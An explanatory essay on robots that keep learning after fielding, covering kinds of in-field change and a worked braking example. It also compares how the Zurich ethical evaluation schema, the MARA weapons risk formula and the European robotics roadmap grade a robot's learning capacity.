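# Robots that learn in the field: grading their learning capacity, explaining what they learned, and freezing them before use

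## What does it mean for a robot to learn in the field?

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines a robot as an automated system that senses its environment and uses motors or other actuators to carry out tasks in the physical world. Robots usually keep the behaviour their makers gave them, but some can change it. Fielding a robot means putting it into real use, outside development and testing. A robot learns in the field when its own experience after fielding lastingly changes how it behaves. Other writers call this "in situ" or "online" learning.

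A robot that learns in the field is hard to vouch for, because a test before fielding shows only how it behaved on the day of the test. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017), a University of Zurich report with Swiss defence funding, makes learning one of five dimensions of a robot's autonomy. It defines learning capacity as how far a robot can adapt its programming and behaviour from data it acquires, and it reserves the top grade for learning that people can explain "only with great effort over a long period".

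### Policies, parameters and training

The most important software here is the policy, the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. A policy can be a line of hand-written code, such as "if the bumper closes, reverse." In many newer robots it is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of stored numbers called parameters. In symbols, a = π_θ(x), where x is the sensor readings, a is the action, π is the policy and θ is the parameters. Training adjusts the parameters automatically, by comparing what the policy did with some measure of success, such as a human demonstration or a numerical score (the "reward" of reinforcement learning), and changing them in a way that should improve the policy's later actions.

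Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, distinguish a robot's policy from its learning rule. The policy maps the robot's summary of its situation to actions, while the learning rule maps its history of experience to policies. A working robot always runs a policy, but it learns in the field only if a learning rule is still running too. With offline learning, learning finishes during development and the robot goes into service as a frozen system, meaning that its learned parameters, θ, keep their starting values throughout use.

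A frozen robot still reacts to its surroundings. If it steps onto ice, its sensor readings change and its policy selects different movements. But if the same readings and internal state recur a year later, the policy will choose among actions exactly as it did before. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) distinguish reacting from learning by speed. In a fast loop, lasting milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts on a fixed policy. In a slow loop, lasting hours to months, accumulated experience changes the policy or some other lasting part of the system. Learning happens only in the slow loop, which most of the humanoid systems they survey lack.

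Behdin and colleagues use "train-then-fix" to describe the habit of training a system, freezing it, and retraining it when its performance has dropped far enough. They argue that this only postpones the problem, because friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely in a simulator, parts wear, and no finite training phase covers everything a robot will meet. Their position paper makes its strongest case for robots that keep receiving some usable measure of how well they are doing. They concede that fixed policies suffice where the world is small enough to master in advance. For example, a program that provably plays perfect checkers has nothing left to learn. Much of what robots do lies between checkers and open country, and how far an engineer can safely freeze a policy depends a good deal on which of the two the task more closely resembles.

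### Three example robots

Three invented robots make the differences concrete.

Robot A is a wheeled vehicle that carries supplies over mixed terrain. Its braking software relies on one number, the friction between the tyres and the ground. Robot A re-estimates this number whenever it brakes and keeps the latest value when it is switched off.

Robot B walks on four legs. Engineers trained its neural-network policy beforehand and froze it before fielding, so its parameters are the same after two years of service as they were on delivery. The engineers chose to freeze the policy, but a legged robot doesn't require this. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments on four-legged walking, letting a pretrained network keep adapting raised task success by up to 90% compared with leaving the same network unchanged.

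Robot C is an arm at a workbench that tries to push a connector into a socket. A camera detects whether the connector went in, and an onboard computer retrains the network on the arm's own trials. Similar robots exist. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment called DayDreamer in which two physical robot arms learned to pick up and place objects from sparse rewards, without a simulator.

### Four changes that go by the name of learning

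A robot that navigates keeps an estimate of its own position, and often a map, and corrects both as sensor readings come in. If someone moves a shelf in a warehouse, the robot updates its map and takes another aisle. Its rule for planning routes stays the same, but a fact the rule uses has changed. Robot A's friction value is also this kind of fact, since it is a single quantity with a physical meaning, and a person could check it independently by dragging a weighted tyre across the ground.

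A position estimate that the next reading overwrites hardly counts as learning. A map or friction value fits the definition of in-field learning given above if the robot keeps it and it changes what the robot does later. Nguyen and colleagues require more for what they call self-evolution. The change must come from experience and last, and the robot must be able to start the process itself by exploring, reflecting or reconfiguring. Robot A would arguably fail that last condition because it measures friction only when it happens to brake.

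The next kind of change adds to the information a network can consult without altering the network itself. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods in which demonstrations, corrections and records of earlier attempts redirect a robot while its neural parameters stay fixed. A packing robot may already know how to grasp every part but still need someone to show it the order in which they go into the box. If it stores the demonstration and retrieves it the next day, it will pack differently with the same parameters, so an inspector who compares only the parameters will miss the change. Huang and colleagues also point out that where a robot holds a change and how long the change lasts are independent. An outside memory can persist for years without any training, and an operator can erase a change in parameters after a single task.

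Robot C changes the parameters themselves. One round of retraining can change many of them at once, and a single parameter seldom has a meaning that a person could check against the world, as friction does. Training on new experience can also overwrite what a network could do before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, which is less of a risk with maps or stored examples. Robot C might therefore improve on the new connector and get worse at the old one. A robot still belongs to this group if part of its network is frozen, because Huang and colleagues count an update to any neural component after deployment as parameter adaptation.

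In central retraining, robots in service log what happens to them, and their maker collects the logs from the whole fleet, retrains the policy on its own computers and sends out a new version. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the robots record successes, failures, human takeovers and recoveries. The developers then identify gaps, gather data aimed at them, update the policy offline, validate the result and release it through a controlled gate. Each robot is frozen between releases, but its behaviour changes from one release to the next, possibly because of something that happened to a different robot in another city. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a variant in which robots across a fleet practise on their own and refine a shared policy using rewards that the model itself predicts.

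Whether fleet retraining counts as in-field learning is partly a matter of taste, because the learning happens across the fleet and each robot only receives the result. For safety, the gate matters more, because it lets someone inspect the new version and refuse it. How useful the gate is depends on how much time that person has. Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool whose makers take an hour and a half to two hours to release a version, collect data and produce the next update. A programmer can dismiss a bad code suggestion with a keystroke, but a robot maker who updated as often would have very little time for physical tests between versions.

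Terms in the literature do not correspond to these four changes. ISO/IEC treat "continuous", "continual" and "lifelong" learning as synonyms for incremental training while the system is operating. Read narrowly, that definition excludes the packing robot with its stored demonstration. Nguyen and colleagues use "continual learning" for the question of what a robot retains from task to task and "online learning" for how quickly it improves through interaction. It is safer to ask what changed than to rely on the maker's term, and Huang and colleagues offer a practical test. The tester removes the supplied demonstration, clears the network's running internal state, blocks access to stored episodes, or restores the old parameters, and runs the same task each time. If one of these steps brings back the old behaviour, the robot was storing the change in the part that step altered. For Robot A, the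 equivalent step is re-entering the old friction value.

### Explainability, predictability and reliability

ISO/IEC list predictability, reliability and explainability as separate properties of a trustworthy system, but people who worry about learning robots tend to treat a lack of any of them as the same complaint. UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, records expert discussions in which participants said that "reliability" and "predictability" mean different things in different communities. Engineers often define such words narrowly enough to measure the property, while lawyers and diplomats may leave them open on purpose.

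Explainability is whether people can find out why a system behaved as it did, and how much effort that takes. For example, suppose a hospital delivery robot stops at a strip of black tape on the floor. A technician reads the log and sees that the downward sensor got no reflection from the tape, and that the software classified this as the top of a staircase. If finding this out takes her an hour, the robot is highly explainable in this respect.

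A system is predictable if people can say in advance what it will do in given conditions. Before the technician arrived, the nurses on that corridor could already predict that the robot would stop at the tape, because they had watched it stop there every day for a week, even though they didn't know why it did.

Reliability is how regularly a system does its job under stated conditions. If the robot delivers 990 of every 1,000 trays on corridors without tape, it is fairly reliable there. It delivers none on the corridor with the tape, so it is useless there even though its behavior is perfectly predictable.

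*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, pairs two of these demands: an AI system should do what people expect of it, and it should do so for intelligible reasons. A robot can meet the first demand without the second. Robot B may walk over gravel ten thousand times and hardly ever fall, and its engineers may predict its fall rate there very well, yet none of them can trace in the parameters why it lifts its left hind foot when it does. It is an open legal question whether such a record can stand in for an explanation. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether good test results are enough to "explain" the outcomes of AI used in military attacks, or whether the missing explanation makes a system legally unacceptable. A frozen robot's test record at least describes the policy it is still running, whereas Robot C's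 describes a policy that the arm has since replaced.

### Robot A on slippery ground

It would be convenient if explainable learning were also safe learning. Robot A shows why it need not be, and the arithmetic is short.

On level ground, a vehicle under full braking slows at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. From speed v it therefore needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop. Robot A updates its estimate after each braking with the rule

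μ ← μ + 0.2 (observed μ − μ)

so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards what the vehicle has just measured. Say that Robot A has been driving on dry tarmac, with μ at 0.7, and turns onto wet clay where the true value is 0.3. It travels at 5 m/s, and to keep things simple its measurements are perfect.

| Brakings on the clay | Estimated μ | Predicted stopping distance | True stopping distance |
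|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.8 m | 4.2 m |
| 1 | 0.62 | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.5 m | 4.2 m |
| 5 | 0.43 | 3.0 m | 4.2 m |
| 10 | 0.34 | 3.7 m | 4.2 m |

After five updates the estimate has covered about two thirds of the gap, and the vehicle still underestimates its stopping distance by 1.2 metres. If it starts to brake three metres from a wall, it hits the wall at about 2.7 m/s, more than half its initial speed, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The remaining error after n updates is 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ, so anyone who knows the rule and the two friction values can predict every row of the table, and an engineer with the log can reconstruct the crash. The learning is fully explainable, but the vehicle dangerously overestimates friction for the first dozen or so brakings, and it has to brake to discover the error.

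A larger step would close the gap sooner. With a step of 0.5 instead of 0.2, five updates bring the estimate to 0.31 and the predicted distance to 4.1 metres. But real measurements are noisy, and a larger step lets more of that noise into the estimate. If the measurements scatter independently around the true value, a step of 0.2 cuts the scatter in the estimate to a third of theirs, whereas a step of 0.5 leaves well over half of it. A single unusual reading from a dry patch could then make the vehicle treat the whole track as dry. Even for Robot A, which has only one number to estimate, the designer has to choose between an estimate that lags and one that jumps about.

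## How does the Zurich schema grade learning capacity?

The University of Zurich's evaluation schema (the Zurich schema) separates its grades for learning largely by how well people can explain what a robot has learned. Robot A's learning is easy to explain but can still lead to a crash. Whether it makes sense to grade learning this way depends on what the grades are for, and their intended purpose is fairly modest.

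### A checklist for buyers

armasuisse Science and Technology, the technology centre of the Swiss defence ministry, funded the work. The schema was meant to help officials who buy robots for armed forces, police and rescue services to spot ethical trouble early, before it costs them money or reputation. It was also meant to feed into the international debate on autonomous weapons.

Markus Christen of the University of Zurich led the project, with Raphael Salvi as research assistant. Thomas Burri worked on the law, Major Joseph Chapa of the US Air Force Academy wrote on security, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and John Sullins worked on the ethics. The team drew on the literature, 21 interviews with outside experts and a two-day workshop in Zurich. People from the Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross attended the workshop but did not endorse the result.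 The grades therefore rest on expert judgement rather than on measurements of robots.

An evaluator works through the schema in three steps. The evaluator first decides whether the machine is an autonomous robot, and then whether its designers gave it the means to harm people or destroy objects. In the third step, the evaluator rates the robot on 29 criteria, plus eight more if it was designed with those means. The evaluator grades the robot's capacity to learn in the first step, and that capacity affects several of the ratings in the third.

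### Low, medium and high

A robot gets a low grade for learning if internal programs or human commands completely determine its behaviour and it cannot learn from past interactions. A bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers by joystick is a clear example.

To be graded medium, a robot must have some capacity to learn and be able to adapt its behaviour to earlier experience, either its own or that of others. The words "or others" are broad enough to include a robot whose maker retrains it centrally on the logs of a whole fleet. Also, either the adaptations must be "reasonably comprehensible for humans in charge", or the developers must have suspended training and someone must have tested the robot before fielding.

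The schema grades a robot as "high" if it has sophisticated machine-learning capacities and uses them to actively explore its surroundings and learn from what happens. According to the description, people can explain this learning and the resulting operation only with great effort over a long period.

The "or" in the medium grade matters because it lets a test stand in for an explanation. Christen and colleagues knew that explanations could be hard to get. Their background chapter describes neural networks as something of a black box, since what a network has learned is spread over the strengths of a great many connections. They borrow a comparison with a memorised phone number, which is somewhere in the brain, though no single place holds its digits in order. If the medium grade required comprehensibility, a network of this kind could not get it, however thoroughly its makers had tested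 it.

Robot A, the supply vehicle that updates its friction estimate, scores medium because any engineer can read the estimate and see why it changed. Counting the update rule as an internal program would lower Robot A's score to low, but it would also keep every computer from scoring above low, because every learning algorithm is a program.

Robot B, the walking robot with the frozen network, also gets a medium, provided its engineers tested it before fielding it. Its network is opaque but no longer changes, whereas Robot A gets a medium because people understand the changes it is still making. A buyer who knows only that both robots scored medium cannot tell whether to ask for the update rule or the test report.

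Robot C, the arm that retrains its own network, would naturally be graded high because it tries out pushes to learn from them and the resulting changes are hard to interpret. Its maker could contest this by showing that engineers can explain the changes quickly. A simpler way to lower the grade is to stop the training before testing the arm. Robot C then qualifies for a medium, even though its network is as hard to explain as before.

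### What the grade decides

The schema's five dimensions of autonomy are learning, autarchy (how far the robot can supply itself with energy), independence from human control, interaction with the environment, and mobility. A robot gets the full evaluation if it rates high on any of them, but not if it rates low on all five. Evaluators judge all other robots case by case, and Christen and colleagues recommend applying the schema when in doubt.

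Under this rule, the learning grade doesn't affect whether an evaluation takes place for many robots. Robots A and B both travel over varied and partly unpredictable ground, which is enough for a high grade in mobility, so they would face the full list of criteria even if they had never learned anything.

The learning grade can determine whether Robot C must be evaluated. Suppose the arm works in an army repair shop, bolted to a bench and plugged into the mains, with a technician nearby who can step in. It would score low for autarchy and mobility and perhaps medium for independence and interaction, so only its high grade for learning would make the evaluation mandatory. Once the engineers have frozen and tested the arm, it no longer has any high grades, and an official may decide whether to evaluate it.

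Freezing a robot lowers its grade because the grade measures autonomy, and a robot that can no longer change itself is less autonomous than one that can. Christen and colleagues state that the five dimensions help the evaluator judge how autonomous a system is, and that measuring its ethical impact is a separate matter. Their example is an ordinary landmine, which falls outside the schema because it reacts in one simple way to whatever comes near it (and isn't a robot), yet can raise serious ethical problems. A system that drops out at the first step is, in their words, not necessarily "ethically safe". A buyer would therefore be mistaken to treat a medium grade for learning as a certificate of ethical safety.

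### How learning affects the later ratings

In the third step, evaluators give each criterion a colour. Green means that the robot meets the criterion reliably enough, and red means that it doesn't. Amber means that there is considerable doubt, or that the uncertainty is too great for a credible rating. Grey means that the criterion does not apply, and evaluators leave it out of the overall assessment. They also weight each criterion as low, medium or high. No number of reds rules a robot out, but the more reds and ambers it has, the stronger the justification its buyer needs for using it. Learning matters most for five of the criteria.

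| Criterion | Green | Amber | Red | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Behaviour has always stayed within predictions | Rare surprises, well explained afterwards, without serious consequences | Behaviour is hard to predict; surprises are likely and hard to explain | No machine learning |
| Training data | Data are available and can explain the learning | Open questions about data or learning | No way to reproduce the learning | No learning capacity |
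| Behaviour recorder | Stores the relevant data safely and securely | Doubts about the data stored, or privacy or security risks | No recorder, or an insecure one | Operating constraints rule out a recorder |
| Safety-feature testing | Initial tests done; test routines exist for all critical features | Tests and routines miss some critical features | No tests or routines | No critical safety features |
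| Dilemma behaviour | Robot can warn operators of likely dilemmas and decides in ways people can follow or justify | Robot stops or withdraws | Decisions are unjustifiable, unpredictable or too opaque | No dilemmas to expect |

**Predictability** carries more weight the more machine learning a robot uses, and evaluators are to establish it by testing the robot extensively within its intended use. Robot B could well earn a green on gravel, which requires that no unpredicted behaviour has ever emerged. This requirement penalises thorough testing. If Robot B does something surprising on one walk in a thousand, a maker who tries it on ten walks has a 99% chance of seeing no surprises and being able to claim a green. A maker who tries the same robot on ten thousand walks should expect about ten surprises and would have to settle for amber at best. A buyer therefore learns little from the colour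 without also knowing the number of trials.

Robot A's crash into the wall fits none of the colours well. Amber covers surprises that people can explain afterwards, but only if they had no serious consequences. Red is for behaviour that is hard to predict and hard to explain, and Robot A's crash is neither, so an evaluator who reads the definitions literally might choose green.

The safety-testing criterion handles Robot A much better. It covers both a first test on delivery and whether the supplier provides a way to check, before a mission, that critical safety features have not degraded. In the earlier example, a single braking test on the wet clay would have shown that Robot A needed 4.2 metres to stop, not the 1.8 its software predicted. This criterion is the best suited to robots that learn in the field, because a pass on delivery is weak evidence about a system that has changed since.

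Christen and colleagues tell evaluators to check whether the data stored by the behaviour recorder really determine what the robot does, and to try reconstructing accidents from them. In the notation a = π_θ(x), the recorder of a frozen robot has to store only the sensor readings x and any internal state of the policy, because one archived copy of the parameters θ is enough for the robot's whole life. Robot C's parameters change, so an investigator also needs to know which ones it was using when the accident happened. If its network had ten million parameters of four bytes each, every snapshot would take up 40 megabytes, and a thousand rounds of retraining would fill 40 gigabytes. The engineers could save space by storing the trials instead and rerunning the training from the start, if the rerun reproduced every step exactly.

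The training-data criterion suits Robot C less well, because its core question is whether operators have access to the *initial* training data. Robot B has only initial training data, which Christen and colleagues accept may sometimes be kept secret for national security. Robot C also learns in the field, so its operator could have every file from the factory and still be unable to explain a habit the arm picked up later. Red applies when nobody can reproduce the learning, so an evaluator who follows the wording of the colours would have to ask for the field data as well.

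Robot C would be grey here because dilemmas hardly arise for an arm that plugs in connectors. A rescue robot faces one when it must choose which of two collapsed buildings to search first. Such a robot can get a red if its decisions are not transparent enough, and the schema lists the robot's mode of learning as one possible reason for the lack of transparency.

These criteria separate several things that the learning grade combines. For instance, a robot can be green for predictability and red for training data, and the buyer will see both ratings. But a robot gets these ratings only if it passes the first step.

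### Problems with the scale

The learning grade combines how much a robot can learn with how hard its learning is to explain. The two often go together, as they do in Robots A and C, but some robots fall between the descriptions. For example, a version of Robot B might have a network that keeps adapting during ordinary walking, without the robot deliberately trying anything new. It would fail both conditions for a medium, because nobody can readily explain the changes and nobody has suspended the training. It wouldn't match the description of a high either, because it doesn't explore actively. Another example is a vehicle that deliberately brakes on every new surface it meets and fills in a small table of friction values. It explores and learns from experience, as a high requires, but its learning is easy to explain because anyone can read the table.

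Combining the two could be defended on the ground that Christen and colleagues treat autonomy partly as "control distance", the distance between a system and its human operator. If a robot learns in ways that its operator cannot follow, that distance arguably grows, so difficulty of explanation has some place in a measure of autonomy. The argument would be more convincing if the scale applied it consistently, but freezing a network lowers its grade without making it any easier to follow.

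The schema doesn't quantify "great effort" or "a long period". Two engineers might need three days to explain why Robot C began to tilt the connector, or they might need three months, and the schema doesn't specify which counts as a high grade. The grade also depends on who does the explaining, since the maker's staff will usually be quicker than a procurement office, and on when they do it, since better analysis tools could lower a robot's grade without any change to the robot. At the time of purchase, nobody may have tried to explain anything the robot learned in use, so the evaluator has to guess. An armed force could measure the effort by picking a few changes that a robot had learned, giving the logs to an engineer who did not build it, and timing the work.

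The medium grade's "reasonably comprehensible for humans in charge" has a similar weakness, because the people in charge may misjudge how well they understand a machine. *Controlling Autonomous Systems in the Security Sector* (Schenk and Vörös, 2022) describes an experiment by Serhiy Kandul of the University of Zurich in which participants had to predict whether a human player or an AI would manage to land a virtual lunar module. They predicted the human's success clearly better than the AI's but were unaware of the difference. Predicting landings in a game differs from following what a robot has learned, but the result is still a reason not to grade a robot by asking its operators whether they feel they understand it.

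Frozen networks cause the most practical difficulty, because the schema's wording allows two grades for them. Once Robot B is in service, an internal program completely determines its behaviour and it cannot learn from past interactions, so it meets the definition of low. If its engineers suspended training and tested it, it also meets the condition for medium. Medium seems to be the intended grade, since the clause about suspended training would otherwise have little to apply to. The word "suspended" may also imply that the robot still has its learning software and could start training again, unlike one whose maker has removed that software, but the schema does not state this distinction.

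The choice between low and medium for learning can decide whether a system is evaluated at all. For example, a searchlight on a fixed mast at a barracks gate might run on mains power and be controlled by a guard, except that a frozen neural network swings the beam towards anything it classifies as a person. An evaluator could fairly call that a simple automated response and grade the searchlight low on the other four dimensions. A low for learning would then exclude it from the schema, while a medium would make it a case for discussion, where someone might ask whether the network recognises people in wheelchairs.

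A low grade for learning can also affect a robot that gets into the full evaluation. The training-data criterion is marked grey if a system has no learning capacity, and grey criteria do not count. An evaluator who grades Robot B low for learning could by the same logic leave out its training data, although those data shaped everything the network does. The predictability criterion avoids this problem because it is marked grey only where no machine learning is involved, and Christen and colleagues advise caution in using that marking.

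Their general caveats answer some of this criticism. They write that the schema is not a decision algorithm, that the dimensions of autonomy interact and are usually hard to quantify, and that some of the later criteria may be worth applying even to systems without autonomy. They also recommend that evaluators let doubtful cases through, and a screening question used that way doesn't need exact units. This resolves most borderline highs, and it would bring in the searchlight too if the evaluator noticed the ambiguity. It helps less with Robot C after freezing, because the arm is clearly a medium. The official who decides whether to evaluate it further can't learn from that grade how well it was tested. The schema requires a test before fielding but does not specify how long it should last, under what conditions it should take place or who should carry it out.

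### The trial of July 2020

Trusilo and Burri (2021), in *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice*, describe applying the schema to four robots at ARCHE, an exercise on a search-and-rescue training ground that reproduces collapsed buildings, fires and floods. They watched the robots at work, then interviewed each team's leader, using the schema's core questions as a guide, and decided the ratings together with the leaders.

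The robots were ANYmal, a four-legged robot that searches underground spaces; Mobula, a fixed-wing drone that catches other drones with a net gun; Armano, a 13-tonne excavator that digs trenches on its own; and RAD Copter, a quadcopter that looks for radioactive material inside buildings. All four scored high on at least one dimension of autonomy, so they went through the full evaluation. Only Mobula had capabilities intended to cause harm, so it was also evaluated on the eight additional criteria.

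ANYmal is the closest of the four to Robot B. It can adapt its behaviour to previous experience during training, but it does not learn during operation. It explores unknown terrain without human input for about an hour before it has to recharge. The team that owned the ANYmal used in the trial later won an underground search competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in September 2021.

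ANYmal still had to be evaluated against the 29 criteria, even though its learning was suspended. Under the schema's wording, a robot that finds its own way through unmapped tunnels would probably score high for mobility, whatever it scores for learning. The other three robots also move and act autonomously. Four robots are a small sample, but they suggest that freezing will seldom exempt a mobile robot from the mandatory evaluation. The gap is more likely to matter for stationary machines like Robot C, but the trial included none.

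Most of the concerns that Trusilo and Burri single out for ANYmal have little to do with learning, so freezing its policy does not address them. Its team had not considered how the robot would look to a frightened person under rubble, and had left its wireless link unencrypted because there was little threat of hacking at the competition. The robot got an amber for dual use and a red for misuse prevention, since nothing in its design would stop someone from sending it into a tunnel to look for enemy fighters.

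The risk of emergent behaviour is more closely related to learning. Such behaviour arises from the interaction of several parts and is hard to predict from any one of them. ANYmal was part of a team of walking and flying robots that merged their maps, and Trusilo and Burri expected emergent behaviour from the team. Even if every robot in a group runs a frozen policy, the group may do things that nobody saw in tests of single robots. In a later post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Trusilo writes that the 2020 evaluations had raised the question of how to deal with this fully. His example is a drone swarm in which each drone becomes less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable. He concludes that predictability depends on the level at which one assesses the system and is not a yes-or-no property. An evaluator using the Zurich schema would therefore have to say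 whether a green for predictability refers to the single robot or to the group.

The trial was a limited test of the schema. Burri had helped to write the schema, armasuisse paid for part of the study, and the leader of the team that built each robot helped to settle its ratings. The trial therefore cannot show whether two evaluators working separately would give the same robot the same grade for learning, which is the most important thing to know about a scale without units. All four robots were also early prototypes still being modified. Trusilo and Burri present their findings as true of these machines at the time of the trial, and they regard the conversations with the engineers as perhaps the most valuable result. For the next version, they plan to explore weights that better reflect how likely a feature is to cause harm.

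They also had trouble deciding what counts as part of a robot. Some of the software it depends on may run on a computer elsewhere, and the schema is poorly suited to assessing pure software. This is a problem for robots that learn by central retraining, because the learning may happen on a server in the maker's office. An evaluator who examines only the robot will find it frozen and may miss the retraining that will change it.

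Timing the evaluation was also difficult. A state that modifies a weapon has to repeat the legal review, but Trusilo and Burri point out that no comparable rule sets when an ethical evaluation should happen. A maker could suspend training, have the robot tested, receive a grade of "medium" for learning, and resume training a year later. No one would have to grade the robot again.

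## How do other scales and definitions treat learning?

The Zurich schema is unusual in grading learning separately. Other scales for robots and weapons usually treat learning as one level in a measure of something else, or mention it only when covering who may authorise a change. The best-known definitions of autonomous weapons leave learning out, although China has proposed one that requires it.

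### One rung out of ten

*First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed a formula that reduces a weapon to a single number. The German foreign ministry funded the research, which was meant to help governments set a political limit beyond which a weapon is too autonomous and too powerful to field.

An assessor scores the weapon from 1 to 10 on fourteen characteristics, including range, speed, kill radius and encryption, and adds up the scores. Three characteristics closely tied to autonomy then count again:

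MARA = S + n(H + E + M)

Here S is the sum of all fourteen scores, H is how little control people have over the weapon, E is how well it interacts with its environment, and M is how abstractly people can phrase its orders. With the recommended weight of n = 1, the maximum is 170. Dickow and colleagues suggest looking more closely at any weapon that reaches half of that, a threshold they call "as simple as it is arbitrary".

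Learning appears only in the scores for E, which cover just navigation. A machine that can steer around obstacles gets a 4, and one that can recognise and classify the objects and people around it gets an 8. A machine that adapts its rules by machine learning gets a 9, and one with "strong" artificial intelligence that takes strategic decisions gets a 10. Because E counts double, moving from 8 to 9 adds two points out of 170. Switching the weapon's radio link from clear text to tactical encryption takes off five, so a maker could add the ability to learn and still lower the weapon's risk score by encrypting the link.

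Dickow and colleagues scored eleven systems, and only an imaginary swarm of poison-carrying robot insects got a 9 for E. A single insect got an 8. The swarm's total was 101 and the single insect's was 90. Learning accounts for at most two of the eleven extra points, while five come from the larger number of times the swarm can kill. Even the 9 may have little to do with learning. The description of the swarm includes chemical signals and a communication network but no machine learning, and Dickow and colleagues raised E for a swarm of armed boats because the boats had to coordinate.

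In a footnote, Dickow and colleagues consider another characteristic, "debugging", which would measure the hours people spent on testing and quality control before fielding. A million hours would score 1, ten hours would score 9, and no systematic testing at all would score 10. This would record the length of testing, which the Zurich schema does not specify. Dickow and colleagues left debugging out of the formula, and they point out that the hours mean little unless one also considers how complex the system is.

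### The European roadmap's ladders

*Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap For Robotics in Europe* (2015) has the most detailed learning scale of those compared here, but its purpose was to set research targets. euRobotics, a European robotics association, says the roadmapping process produces recommendations to the European Commission for research calls. A high level on this scale therefore counts as progress, whereas a high MARA score is a warning.

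The roadmap separates adjustment from adaptation, much as Nguyen and colleagues separate reacting from learning. A walking robot adapts if it changes how it responds to slippery surfaces because of how often it has fallen on them. Adaptation must improve performance by some measure, and it can take about a second in a fast motor controller, or days or weeks for a whole task.

Adaptability is graded on three scales, each running from 0 to 4, for the robot's parameters, its software components and its tasks. At level 0, nothing changes with experience. At level 1, the robot recognises that it ought to adapt but does not. At level 2, it changes single parameters, components or tasks. At level 3, it changes several parameters or tasks together, or a whole chain of processing steps. At level 4, several robots or other software agents share adaptations, and each applies them to itself.

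Level 1 is useful for frozen robots. If Robot B, the frozen walker, counted its falls and reported that they were becoming more frequent, it would reach level 1 without changing any parameters, and its maker would know to retrain it. Level 3 for parameters is too broad. The roadmap's example is a robot that tunes a few image filters over time, but a robot that retrains ten million network parameters would get the same level. A person could write down and check the new filter settings, but could hardly do the same for the network.

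The roadmap also distinguishes adaptation from acquiring knowledge about the environment, which makes Robot A, the supply vehicle, harder to place. A 2 seems fairer than a 0, because Robot A changes a stored parameter according to its own braking record. An assessor could still give it a 0, since friction between the tyres and the ground is a fact about the environment and the vehicle could be said to have acquired knowledge rather than adapted. But the roadmap's examples of adaptation include a controller that compensates for increased friction in a motor, which is much the same calculation.

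### Robots A, B and C on three scales

The table compares the Zurich grades with the MARA score for E and two of the roadmap's ladders. Robots A and B both get a 5 for E, on the assumption that they can plan a route around obstacles. MARA is for weapons and none of the three robots is armed, but E can be scored without reference to a weapon.

| Robot | Zurich grade for learning | MARA score for E (1–10) | Roadmap: parameters (0–4) | Roadmap: tasks (0–4) |
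|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vehicle that updates its friction estimate | Medium | 5, or 9 if the update rule counts as machine learning | 2 | 0 |
| B: walking robot with a frozen network | Medium, if tested | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C: arm that retrains its own network | High | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Robot C gets the highest learning grade from the Zurich schema and the roadmap, but it scores 1, the lowest possible, on E, which measures only how a machine navigates. Dickow and colleagues gave the same score to Phalanx, a ship's gun that can turn and tilt but cannot travel. An arm bolted to a bench would stay at 1 even if it spent years teaching itself new ways to insert a connector.

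Another problem is that Robot A could receive two different scores for E, depending on how an assessor classifies its update rule. The rule is a single line of arithmetic, which some engineers would call machine learning and others would call a filter. If the assessor accepts it as machine learning, Robot A's score rises four levels to 9. This places it above a machine that can recognise people, although Robot A may be unable to distinguish a person from an object. The scale works only if machines acquire these abilities in the listed order, but a machine can learn without being able to recognise objects.

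Robots A and B have the same Zurich grade but differ on the roadmap, because Robot B no longer changes. Robot B's zeros on the roadmap accurately describe its in-field learning, but a buyer could misread them. It still runs on an opaque network, and the adaptability levels measure only how much a robot changes, not how hard the changes are to explain. The roadmap also lists "learning ability" as a component of cognitive ability, so the adaptability levels are only part of its treatment of learning.

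### Who may authorise a change?

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 questions that a buyer or commander could ask before giving a machine the power to decide, and sorted them into 13 dimensions. Their study for the US Navy's research office, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, uses questions instead of levels of autonomy because they regard autonomy as a spectrum and think that attempts to define levels on it impede progress.

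Learning isn't one of the 13 dimensions, but two questions under legal accountability are about it. One is whether only the people accountable for a system can authorise "in situ changes" to its configuration that result from incoming data. The other is whether the system's settings can allow or forbid it to develop its own criteria for selecting and engaging targets. A "no" points to a possible risk that the developer or commander must reduce or accept, but it doesn't disqualify the system. Buyers can also rewrite a question as a contract requirement.

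For Robot C, the answer to the first question depends on what authorising a change means. If a supervisor switches on retraining on Monday, she has authorised the learning but hasn't seen any of the changes it will produce by Friday. If she must approve every new version of the network before the arm uses it, she needs a way to judge each version, such as a fixed set of trial insertions. For Robot A, approving each change would be impractical, because someone would have to confirm a new friction value every time the vehicle braked. A rule about authorisation therefore has to account for how often a robot changes.

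A German working group on robots for space, the deep sea and disaster areas assumed the robot would learn and focused on what it can do at a given moment. In the group's 2021 white paper, *Competent in use*, Beyerer proposes that such a robot should continually assess whether it is competent for its current task. The less competent it is, the more a person takes over, up to full remote control. The robot's autonomy can therefore rise and fall during a mission, which a grade given at purchase can't reflect.

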